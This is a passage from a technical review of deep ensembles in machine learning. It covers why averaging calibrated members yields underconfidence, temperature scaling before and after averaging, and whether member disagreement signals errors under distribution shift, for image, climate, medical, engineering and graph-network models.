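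Weight decay showed a similar but weaker pattern. In three of the four tasks, the weight decay that minimised validation NLL was smaller for the ensemble than for a single member. Choosing the weight decay for the ensemble had a small benefit. For the Wide ResNets, it lowered the ensemble's NLL from 0.129 to 0.127 and its expected calibration error from 0.009 to 0.006. For the fully connected networks, it lowered the ensemble's error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised its calibration error from 0.001 to 0.004.

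### Why averaging makes calibrated members underconfident

At $c = 0.88$ each member of the invented ensemble is perfectly calibrated, but the ensemble is underconfident on the 84 inputs where the members agree, since its confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 95%. Raising $c$ to 0.952 makes the ensemble perfectly calibrated but the members overconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that this happens whenever calibrated members differ. For two classes, let $Y$ be 1 if the true class is A and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the predicted probability of A. They define the deviation from calibration as

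$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb E\big[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big].$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error that the prediction itself implies. The difference is zero for a calibrated predictor, positive if the predictor is overconfident on the whole and negative if it is underconfident. For an average of $M$ members with equal weights, a short calculation gives

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \text{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big].$$

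Averaging therefore always lowers the score, and lowers it more when the members differ more. If every member has a score of zero, the ensemble's score is negative whenever any two members differ. In the invented ensemble at $c = 0.88$, each member's score is zero and the members' probabilities differ by 0.76 on 16% of the inputs. The last term is therefore ½ × 0.16 × 0.76² = 0.046, and the ensemble's score is −0.046. At $c = 0.952$, the members' score of 0.065 cancels the last term, so the ensemble's score is zero.

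For two classes, the formula can also be used to derive the equality between disagreement and test error that Jiang and colleagues explained by calibration. If each member puts probability 1 on the class it votes for, its deviation from calibration is its error rate, and the last term is the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree. The score of the averaged votes is then the average error rate minus the disagreement rate. If the vote shares are calibrated, this score is zero, so the two rates are equal. An ensemble can therefore be calibrated even when its members are completely overconfident, provided that their disagreement rate equals their average error rate.

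Real ensembles show the same loss of confidence. Rahaman and Thiery averaged the predictions of 30 networks trained on small subsets of image collections, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The averaged predictions were consistently less confident than those of the individual networks. Lower confidence improves calibration if the networks are overconfident, as standard networks usually are, and harms it if they are already calibrated or underconfident.

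Underconfident networks are common when training uses mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The blended labels also discourage extreme margins, because assigning probability 1 to one class incurs a large loss when the target is split between two. With mixup on the full CIFAR data sets, averaging raised the calibration error of two other methods that combine several predictions. For Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, the error rose from 4.9% for single predictions to 9.1% for the average of twenty. For SWAG, which samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to one training run, it rose from 3.3% to 5.5%.

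Wu and Gales (2021) reached a similar conclusion about deep ensembles. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's summary, an ensemble of individually calibrated members is not necessarily calibrated and can be underconfident, while some overfitting by the members can improve the ensemble's calibration. Sollich and Krogh argued in 1995 that overfitting by the members can also make an ensemble's predictions more accurate.

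### Temperature scaling before and after averaging

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a number $T$, the temperature, after training. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less confident. Practitioners usually choose the value that gives the lowest NLL on validation data. For an ensemble, they can fit a separate temperature to each member, divide every member's logits by one shared temperature fitted to the averaged prediction, or average the probabilities first and rescale the result.

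Suppose the members of the invented ensemble have trained until $c = 0.99$. Fitting a temperature to each member separately gives $T = 2.31$ and lowers its confidence to 0.88, which leaves the ensemble underconfident. Fitting a shared temperature to the ensemble gives $T = 1.53$ and a confidence of 0.952, which leaves the ensemble calibrated. Scaling after averaging gives the same result here, because it lowers 0.99 to 0.952 on inputs where the members agree and leaves 0.5 unchanged where they split.

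Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured the effect on networks trained with weight decay. They held out 5% of the data for every member to fit the temperatures. The shared temperature scales the logits before averaging. The table gives expected calibration errors.

| Network | Ensemble: unscaled | Ensemble: one temperature per member | Ensemble: shared temperature | Average member: unscaled | Average member: own temperature | Average member: shared temperature |
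|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Graph | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Fully connected | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Recurrent | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.035 |

The Wide ResNets behaved as the theory predicts: separate temperatures improved the members but harmed the ensemble, while a shared temperature improved the ensemble but harmed the members. Separate temperatures more than halved the calibration error of the recurrent networks' members but doubled that of their ensemble. All temperature scaling harmed the graph networks, perhaps because 5% of their data is only about 164 compounds, too few for a stable estimate of the temperature. The differences were tiny for the fully connected networks.

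Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions before fitting a single temperature. They report that this can halve the calibration error of a standard deep ensemble when training data are scarce. In a comparison with one seed, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found almost no difference in NLL or calibration between this method and applying a shared temperature before averaging. Their results depended instead on whether they fitted the temperature to the ensemble or to its individual members.

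Scaling the logits can change the ensemble's decision only if it is done before averaging. Suppose three members have logits of 6, −1.5 and −1.5 for class A against class B. Their average probability of A is 0.45, so the ensemble chooses B. Dividing the logits by 4 moves the first member's probability toward 0.5 by less than it moves each of the others', because the first was close to 1. The average rises to 0.54 and the ensemble chooses A, although each member still favors the same class as before.

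Temperature scaling and early stopping have partly the same effect. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that applying a shared temperature to ensembles stopped under the joint rule gave no consistent improvement across the four tasks. In the invented ensemble, stopping at $c = 0.952$ also leaves nothing for a temperature to correct.

### What rescaling cannot recover

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not functional collapse. If two members have the same logits on an input, dividing both by any $T$ still gives them identical probabilities, so the mutual information stays at zero. Rescaling the averaged prediction can raise its total entropy, but adds no information about which inputs the training data left undetermined, because it acts on a single distribution.

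Rescaling also fails to restore the original disagreement when members have moved close together but still differ. In the linear example with starting weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), overtraining left the members with logits of 7 and 3 at the input (1, −1/3) and cut their mutual information from 0.28 to 0.015 nats. A temperature of about 2 raises it to only 0.034 nats, and no other temperature does noticeably better. The members originally disagreed because they predicted opposite classes, and rescaling cannot make them do so again.

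Overtraining does not change the gap between the two logits, so a measure based on the spread of logits would still show the original disagreement. In deep networks, however, the features also change during training, so the gap may not persist.

A single temperature also applies the same correction to every input. Rahaman and Thiery sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from a training set of 1,000 images and found that overconfidence grew with distance, especially for ensembles trained with little mixup. A temperature fitted on validation images corrects the average error on similar images, but it can leave predictions too cautious near the training data and too confident far from it, where uncertainty estimates matter most.

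### What changes together with the margin

These experiments change the number of training steps, the size of the members or the amount of weight decay, rather than setting the margin directly. Several other properties therefore change along with the margin.

Higher accuracy, rather than larger margins, is one possible explanation for the lower mutual information of Fredsgaard and Schmidt's fully connected networks. The members they trained under the joint rule made fewer errors, which by itself limits how often members can disagree. Dividing the vote disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues did, would help to separate the effect of accuracy from that of margins.

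Longer training also increases weight norm, because the weights keep growing after the network fits its data, as *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) notes. Weight decay limits this growth, so training without it indirectly tests the effect of weight norm. The next table, calculated from the results of Fredsgaard and Schmidt, shows how much better the ensemble was than its average member, first with the weight decay that suited a single member and then with none.

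| Network | Gain in NLL, with decay | Gain in NLL, without | Gain in error rate, with decay | Gain in error rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.031 | 0.200 | 0.82 points | 1.44 points |
| Graph | 0.037 | 0.331 | 0.88 points | 0.90 points |
| Fully connected | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.08 points | 0.14 points |
| Recurrent | 0.109 | 0.757 | 2.41 points | 4.32 points |

The gain in NLL is the average ambiguity $D$, and it was larger without weight decay in every case. If larger weights had made the members nearly identical, the gain would have shrunk. But most of the increase probably comes from scale. In the graph networks, the ambiguity grew ninefold while the gain in error rate barely changed, as expected if the members predicted mostly the same classes as before but with higher confidence. For the Wide ResNets, averaging removed about the same share of the members' errors with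 weight decay (17%) as without it (18%).

These figures count against the simple claim that weaker limits on the weights make members agree on familiar test data. They do not cover inputs unlike the training data, where the linear theory predicts the most harmful agreement. Weight decay is also an imprecise control. Three of the four architectures use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network so that the size of many weights does not affect the output. Weight decay therefore changes how those networks learn as well as how large their logits become.

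Longer training also changes the features members learn and the labels they memorise. Features in the hidden layers might become more similar across members for reasons unrelated to margin. If some training labels are wrong, a network usually has to memorise them to fit the data perfectly. All members of a deep ensemble see the same wrong labels, so they may all make the same mistakes on similar inputs. Longer training would then increase both agreement and test loss because of the noisy labels.

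Short training does not guarantee disagreement either. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also trained BatchEnsembles, whose members share most of their weights and differ only in small sets of multipliers. When the multipliers started close to 1, joint stopping ended training after about 12 passes, and the mutual information was only 0.007. When each multiplier started randomly at 1 or −1, training lasted about 40 passes and the mutual information was 0.106. The low disagreement in the shorter runs came from the members' similar starting points. Penalties that push members apart during training can also change disagreement without a longer run, but Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that the value of these penalties for large networks is disputed, citing *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023).

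A direct test would use data with clean labels and train the same members to each margin in different ways, for example with ordinary and normalised gradients, so that the number of steps and the margin no longer rise together. If disagreement on unfamiliar inputs tracked the margin regardless of the number of steps, and still fell as the margin grew after adjusting for accuracy, that would be evidence that the margin itself caused the fall.

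## Tests of whether disagreement predicts errors better than one model's confidence

Few experiments control the margin, but many researchers have tested ordinarily trained ensembles on inputs that differ from the training data. They usually compare the ensemble with a single network, whose confidence requires no extra computation. The ensemble may outperform the network because its averaged prediction is better, or because disagreement between its members reveals errors that one network's confidence misses. Only the second reason would support treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance.

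### The benchmark that made ensembles a standard

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several approximate Bayesian methods. They rotated or moved handwritten digits, and distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. They tested text classifiers on newsgroup posts about topics absent from training. They also replaced a growing share of the categories in 37 million online advertising records with random ones.

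Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the test data shifted further from the training data. On photographs, most methods had similar calibration errors under small shifts, but ensembles had the lowest errors under large ones. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but deteriorated quickly as the shift grew. Ensembles of five models had most of the benefit of ensembles of up to fifty.

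Other methods did better than ensembles in some tests. On shifted digits, variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight, did best despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. On the advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the categories were random. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others).

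These rankings concern the averaged prediction. Ovadia and colleagues measured its accuracy, calibration and entropy without separating disagreement from the members' own uncertainty, so the benchmark doesn't show whether disagreement explained the result. They also tested whether ensembles did better only because they had more weights. Extra size alone did not explain the result, since single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional network) were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and large shifts.

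### Disagreement at a fixed level of single-model uncertainty

The usual explanation was that the shared training data constrain the members less on unfamiliar inputs, so they disagree more there. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting each ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. For an ensemble,

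$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c (p_{m,c}-\bar p_c)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}.$$

If one of two members gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' own uncertainty.

Abe and colleagues calculated disagreement and average member uncertainty for every image in a familiar test set and a shifted one. They then fitted a smooth curve to each set to estimate the expected disagreement at each level of average member uncertainty. If disagreement carried separate information about the shift, the curve for shifted images would lie above the curve for familiar ones. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the two sets together 100 times and refitted the curves.

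They ran this test on ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five members in each ensemble. The shifted images had the same classes as the training data but came from new collections or were artificially distorted. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, as earlier studies had found, but the two curves nearly coincided. The differences were usually a few percent or statistically insignificant, though a few combinations of architecture and distortion showed large increases.

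An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose easy images always have an average member uncertainty of 0.05 and a disagreement of 0.01, while hard images always have 0.30 and 0.10. If 10% of familiar images and 50% of shifted images are hard, the mean disagreement rises from 0.019 to 0.055. But once an image's average member uncertainty is known, its disagreement adds no information about the shift.

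Abe and colleagues contrast this with a Gaussian process, whose Bayesian posterior they could calculate exactly. They drew 25 noisy points from a curve between 0 and 5 and examined the model's uncertainty from −5 to 5. The noise variance was $\sin^2(x) + 0.01$, which is 0.58 at both 4 and −4. The posterior variance is much higher at −4 because that input is far from the data, whereas 4 is surrounded by data. On average, inputs outside the range of the data had higher posterior variance than inputs inside it with the same noise level, a pattern the ensembles did not show.

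Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, and they advise caution in using disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But the comparison with the Gaussian process is not quite even. The noise in the Gaussian process follows a known formula that does not depend on where the data lie, whereas the average uncertainty of ensemble members is learned and rises on shifted images. Holding that average fixed therefore removes some of the response to unfamiliar inputs as well as the noise. The test shows that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty on these images, but it does not show that disagreement fails to respond to the shift.

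### Whether a larger network gives the same gains

For the Brier score, the ensemble's improvement over its average member equals the disagreement term above, whatever the true label is. Abe and colleagues therefore asked whether a larger single network improves predictions on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network with almost the same overall Brier score (0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar images).

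Across individual images, the gains from the ensemble and from the larger network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is expected because both gains are measured from the same small network's score. But the gains were also about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. This agrees with Dern and colleagues' theory that variance between members reflects limited capacity.

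Single networks that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, and Abe and colleagues found that ensembles follow the same trend. An ensemble's accuracy, NLL and Brier score under shift were about what one would expect from a single network that did equally well on familiar data. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble did not change this.

Abe and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Ovadia and colleagues, whose larger networks gained nothing under medium and large shifts. But Ovadia and colleagues doubled the filters of a given network, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble's performance. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always easy, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

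### Detecting foreign images at ImageNet scale

A network can classify shifted images correctly because they still belong to the training classes, but any label it gives a foreign image is wrong because the image belongs to none of them. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested whether mutual information could detect foreign images from nine sources.

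The table gives false-positive rates, in percent, at a true-positive rate of 95%. Xia and Bouganis, in a later paper, treat familiar images as the positives. Under that convention, the false-positive rate is the share of foreign images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Foreign images | Entropy of one network | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
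|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 82.3 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| Caltech-45 (objects) | 64.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 79.4 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 70.8 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 78.4 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 59.2 | 57.2 | 52.3 | 90.1 |
| Mean over all nine sources | 62.1 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 78.8 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of one network on all four sources shown. Xia and Bouganis report that it was 30–40% worse on some sources, and the iNaturalist result shows that they mean percentage points. The ensemble still had an advantage over one network, but most of that advantage came from averaging the members' entropies, which does not measure disagreement.

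They trace the failure to the members' own uncertainty. On many foreign images, every member's prediction is uncertain, which leaves little room for the kind of disagreement that mutual information measures. The images that average entropy detects most easily can therefore have low mutual information. Familiar and foreign images with the same average entropy also had similar mutual information, much as Abe and colleagues found for shifted images.

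The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. This dataset contains only images from outside the training classes that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that confident members have more room to disagree. Selecting images this way also puts single-network confidence at a disadvantage, and the result does not show how often such images occur in practice. Still, disagreement could be worth the extra computation for catching errors that one network makes confidently and other networks do not share.

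Xia and Bouganis explain the ensemble's remaining advantage by treating each member as a detector that sorts images into familiar and foreign. Different members miss different foreign images. If one member gives a foreign image an uncertainty of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, only the first detects it at a threshold of 0.5, but their average of 0.6 is also above the threshold. The members' diversity therefore helps even when the score is their average uncertainty rather than their disagreement.

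This explanation implies that averaging should also improve scores that work better than entropy. Xia and Bouganis tried the Energy score, $-\ln\sum_k e^{v_k}$, where $v_k$ are the logits. Replacing entropy with this score lowered a single network's mean false-positive rate from 62.1% to 47.7%, and averaging the score over five members lowered the rate to 43.4%. Changing the score for one network helped more than adding four networks and keeping entropy.

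### Ensembles against larger networks at equal cost

Even if a larger network can match an ensemble, it may need more computation to do so. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared larger networks with ensembles of only two members on ImageNet. They measured the number of multiplications each needed, using five sizes of EfficientNet and five of MobileNet-V2, two families of image classifiers designed to need little computation.

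One task was to decline the most uncertain images so that no more than 5% of the accepted predictions were wrong. Enlarging a small network helped slightly more than pairing it with another. With more computation available, a pair could accept more images than a single network that used the same amount of computation.

A pair needs less computation if the second member runs only when it might change the decision. Xia and Bouganis ran the first member on every image and the second only on images whose uncertainty was close to the threshold for acceptance, about 20% of the familiar ones. With ResNet-50s, this cascade accepted 57.0% of images at the 5% error limit, compared with 54.2% for one network and 57.5% for the full pair. The cascade used 20% more computation than one network, while the full pair used 100% more.

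Pairs were also more dependable than larger single networks at detecting foreign images. They consistently did better than their own members, whereas enlarging a network did not always improve detection, and larger EfficientNets sometimes did worse on iNaturalist. This is a practical reply to Abe and colleagues, since someone who doesn't know in advance which larger network will work may prefer an ensemble. It does not support disagreement as a measure, because Xia and Bouganis used the confidence of the averaged prediction for the first task and the members' average Energy for the second.

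### Climate forecasts, brain scans and engineering models

Disagreement did better in more recent applied studies, although they tested it in different ways. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) used neural networks to forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a recurring warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, in climate model simulations. Each network received three months of ocean temperature, heat content and wind data, and predicted which of four phases would occur in each of the next 24 months.

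The researchers trained three ensembles of 100 members each on simulated data that began in 1850 and ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098. They tested all three on separate simulations that continued to 2098 under a warming scenario, and repeated the main analysis with ensembles of ten. Forecasts worsened during the twenty-first century, and from about 2040 disagreement rose together with the members' negative log-likelihood (NLL). Both rose more in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate.

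The average entropy of the members was a poor warning by comparison. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly as the forecasts got worse, so the members became more confident while disagreement increased. This seems to differ from the pattern that Abe and colleagues found, in which disagreement and average entropy rose together, but it does not directly refute their finding. McAfee and Barnes report that the correlation between the two turned negative at long lead times, so a fall in entropy could accompany more disagreement even if the relation between them had not changed. Comparing disagreement before and after the shift at equal entropy would show whether that relation changed.

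Disagreement was a better indicator of whether the shift was present than of how large the errors were. It rose most at short lead times, while the relative increase in NLL was larger at five to ten months. It also rose by similar amounts for all starting phases, though forecasts that began in the cold phase, La Niña, deteriorated most. McAfee and Barnes therefore recommend using disagreement to warn of harmful shift, not to predict how large the errors will be.

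McAfee and Barnes also report Wang and Wang's (2025) finding that ensembles of overfitted networks have benefits that enlarging one network does not provide, but they consider it unclear whether this holds for well-calibrated members. Their own members were well calibrated on familiar data and had trained with a penalty on large weights, so their success is little evidence about ensembles trained to very large margins.

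In a smaller test, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (Shet, Liang and Zhang, 2026) trained three networks from different seeds to mark tumours in brain scans. The study then degraded scans from 271 patients not used in training, using noise, blur, uneven brightness and changes in contrast. Under the most uneven brightness, a single network's calibration error rose by about 25% but its average uncertainty rose by only 5%, while disagreement among the three networks rose by 23%. Under the strongest blur, disagreement rose by 31%.

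These percentages overstate the contrast somewhat, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is a squared quantity. In standard deviations, the increases are about 11% and 14%, still at least twice the 5% increase in the single network's uncertainty. The results also relate average uncertainty across patients to the severity of the damage, so they do not establish that disagreement is highest for the patients with the worst segmentations. Error detection at individual points in a scan weakened slightly as the damage increased, with AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86.

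The damage to the scans was artificial. Shet and colleagues also submitted segmentations for 451 patients from unfamiliar sources to a public challenge, and these were worse than the segmentations for their own held-out patients. But the submission used a different ensemble, whose members had trained on overlapping parts of the data, and the uncertainty analysis did not include it. The study therefore supports disagreement as a signal of degraded scans, but it did not test how disagreement changes with new hospitals or patient groups.

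*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared deep ensembles with dropout and a Gaussian-process method, using networks that replace slow simulations of car crashes and of airflow around cars and aircraft wings. It tested how uncertainty related to prediction errors at individual locations, to unfamiliar designs, and to errors in derived quantities such as drag. On one set of car designs, all three methods generally gave higher uncertainty at locations with larger errors. Once rescaled on validation data, their error bars also contained roughly the intended share of true values on familiar designs.

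The best method depended on the data set and the measure. Tangsali and colleagues therefore treat the ranking of errors and the response to unfamiliar designs as properties that need separate tests. They also warn that an ensemble with highly correlated members shows little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong. This matters particularly for large engineering models, for which only small ensembles are practical.

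### Why a failed test rarely identifies the cause

A detection rate or an AUROC can show whether disagreement is useful for a particular decision on particular data, but not why it failed, since several faults produce the same score. If mutual information is close to zero on an image unlike the training data, the members may all have been confident in the same class or all unsure in the same way. The average entropy of their predictions is low in the first case and high in the second, where a single network's low confidence would have flagged the image anyway.

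Agreement on a wrong answer is the dangerous case, and its cause remains hidden. The cause could be large margins, an architecture that allows few alternatives, or a misleading pattern in the training data that every member learned. The world may also have changed in a way that the inputs do not reveal. McAfee and Barnes note that disagreement cannot detect such a change, however diverse the members are.

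Comparing benchmarks does not separate these causes either. Ovadia and colleagues trained their advertising networks for one pass through the data and their CIFAR-10 networks for 200, but the two tasks also differed in architecture, optimiser settings, noise and type of shift. A stronger result for disagreement on one task would therefore be almost no evidence about the effect of longer training.

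The climate study comes closer to identifying a cause because McAfee and Barnes changed the training data while keeping the architecture the same. When they extended the period the data covered, disagreement about the future climate rose less. This is good evidence that missing data produced much of the disagreement. The study does not show how much the members with missing data would have disagreed if they had trained to a much larger margin.

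## Cases of collapse in large, graph and fine-tuned models

Ensemble members can agree because of their architecture, size or shared starting point, even if their training margins are small. Researchers have found unusually similar members in graph networks, very wide networks and models that start from one pretrained network. Each case suggests a different experiment for finding the cause.

### Graph networks

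A graph network makes predictions about data made up of nodes and links, such as road maps and molecules. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates a node's description by combining it with its neighbours' descriptions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested ensembles of five such networks on eight data sets, four for classification and four for regression.

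The worst failure was on PEMS, where the task is to estimate traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some of its nodes. The table compares the ensemble with a constant prediction (a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training speeds), a Bayesian version of the neural network, and a Gaussian process defined on the graph.

| Method | NLL | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
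| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess, but its error bars were so narrow that its NLL was much worse. Each network was overconfident, and the members disagreed too little to widen the ensemble's error bars enough. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured nodes, where it should have been lowest.

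On the other data sets, the ensembles generally beat the constant guess but barely improved on a single network. Vieira and colleagues express the gain as a likelihood ratio, $\exp(\text{NLL}_{\text{single}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$. In three of the four classification tasks, the ensemble gave the true answers less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did. The gain was about 1% in the fourth, compared with about 20% in classic vision benchmarks. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and reached roughly 14% on one data set, with a wide confidence interval. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results.

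Most of the regression gain came from better point predictions. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's mean prediction but removed the disagreement term from its variance, and the NLL hardly changed on two of the three data sets.

Two results suggest that the training data did not determine the answers well enough to justify the members' close agreement. On PEMS, the Gaussian process gave much higher epistemic uncertainty than the ensemble and had a far better NLL. In the second, the networks were trained on nodes in sparsely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes in dense ones. On one data set, the ensemble's share of explained variance fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

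Vieira and colleagues also averaged the members' weights into a single network. If the members had nearly the same weights, this network should have done at least as well as one member. It generally did worse, and in regression its point predictions were about as poor as the constant guess. The members therefore had different weights but made nearly the same predictions, which is functional collapse, at least on the tested inputs.

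The regression results also count against margin as a general explanation, because the members agreed closely even though regression has no classes and so no classification margin. Margin could still have contributed in the classification tasks, since Vieira and colleagues did not measure it and so can't rule it out.

Some graph ensembles do not collapse. Averaging Fredsgaard and Schmidt's graph networks for chemical compounds raised the likelihood by about 4% with weight decay and 39% without it. Much of the larger gain probably came from scale, but averaging identical predictions would have produced no gain.

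### How smoothing limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to message passing, which tends to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions. If all members fit the labelled nodes and none changes its prediction much from one node to the next, the members have little room to differ in between. To make this precise, they measure the roughness of a set of predictions $f$ by its Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences across all links:

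$$\mathcal E(f) = \sum_{\text{links } \{i,j\}} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

Suppose that the average energy over seeds is at most $\rho$ and that every member fits the labelled nodes exactly. The theorem then limits the total variance between members:

$$\sum_v \operatorname{Var}[f(v)] \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels. The number $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the unlabelled part of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of linked nodes. It is small when some unlabelled nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

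The proof splits each member's predictions into the ensemble mean and a deviation from it. The average energy of the members equals the energy of the mean plus the average energy of the deviations. The mean also fits the labels, so its energy is at least $\mathcal E_{\min}$, and the average energy of the deviations is therefore at most $\rho - \mathcal E_{\min}$. The deviations are zero at the labelled nodes, and $\lambda$ is the least energy per unit of squared size that a signal can have if it is zero there.

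For example, if three nodes are linked in a row and the end nodes have labels 0 and 2, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 1, with energy 1 + 1 = 2. If half the members predict 0.5 and half predict 1.5, each has energy 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The middle node has two links, so $\lambda = 2$, and the bound is (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25, which equals the variance between the members. If two unlabelled nodes are instead linked in a chain to one labelled node, $\lambda$ falls to 0.38, and the same 0.5 of energy above the minimum allows a total variance of up to 1.31.

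The argument requires the members to fit the labels. Smoothness alone would let them differ by any constant, because adding the same number to every node's prediction does not change the differences across links. A more general version of the theorem allows imperfect fits by adding a term for the error at the labelled nodes.

The theorem assumes that $\rho$ is small but doesn't prove this for trained networks. To support the assumption, Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier result for graph networks with $l$ layers and no bias terms, in which the energy of the nodes' descriptions is at most of order $(s\bar\lambda)^l$. The graph determines $\bar\lambda$, which is below 1, and $s$ bounds the squared size of the weight matrices. If $s\bar\lambda$ is 0.5, four layers reduce this limit to about 6% of its starting value. But $s$ depends on training and can grow with the weights, so overtraining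 could weaken the guarantee, which is another reason to keep smoothing separate from the margin mechanism.

Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not account for training dynamics. It can't explain on its own why the Bayesian graph network did better than the ensemble on PEMS, since both use message passing. It also covers only predictions about nodes, whereas two of the eight data sets required predictions about whole molecules. And because it is only an upper limit on disagreement, members may still agree when the graph allows them to differ.

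A small controlled experiment by Vieira and colleagues supports the mechanism more directly. They trained ensembles on a path of 100 nodes, using both graph networks and ordinary networks that ignore the links. All the members fitted the labelled nodes perfectly. The ordinary networks' predictions varied freely between those nodes, while the graph networks' deviations were smooth and became very small in a deeper network.

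### Ensembles of ensembles

Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose the predictions of independently trained networks at some input have variance $v$, and each member of a larger ensemble is itself the average of $n$ such networks. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right] = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n v = \frac{v}{n}.$$

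With 16 networks in each group, the variance between groups is one sixteenth of the variance between single networks. When differences are small, mutual information is roughly proportional to variance, so it falls at the same rate. Kirsch, in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse.

The disagreement has moved from between the groups to within them. By the chain rule of information theory, the mutual information of all the networks equals the mutual information between groups plus the average mutual information within them. Suppose four networks give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.37 nats. If each pair combines a network that gives 0.9 with one that gives 0.1, both pairs predict 0.5 on average, so the mutual information between pairs is zero and all 0.37 nats lie within them.

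Kirsch first demonstrated the effect on a curve with four training points. Across ten groups of small networks, uncertainty between groups fell steadily as each group grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed the same pattern, so the effect does not depend on how neural networks train.

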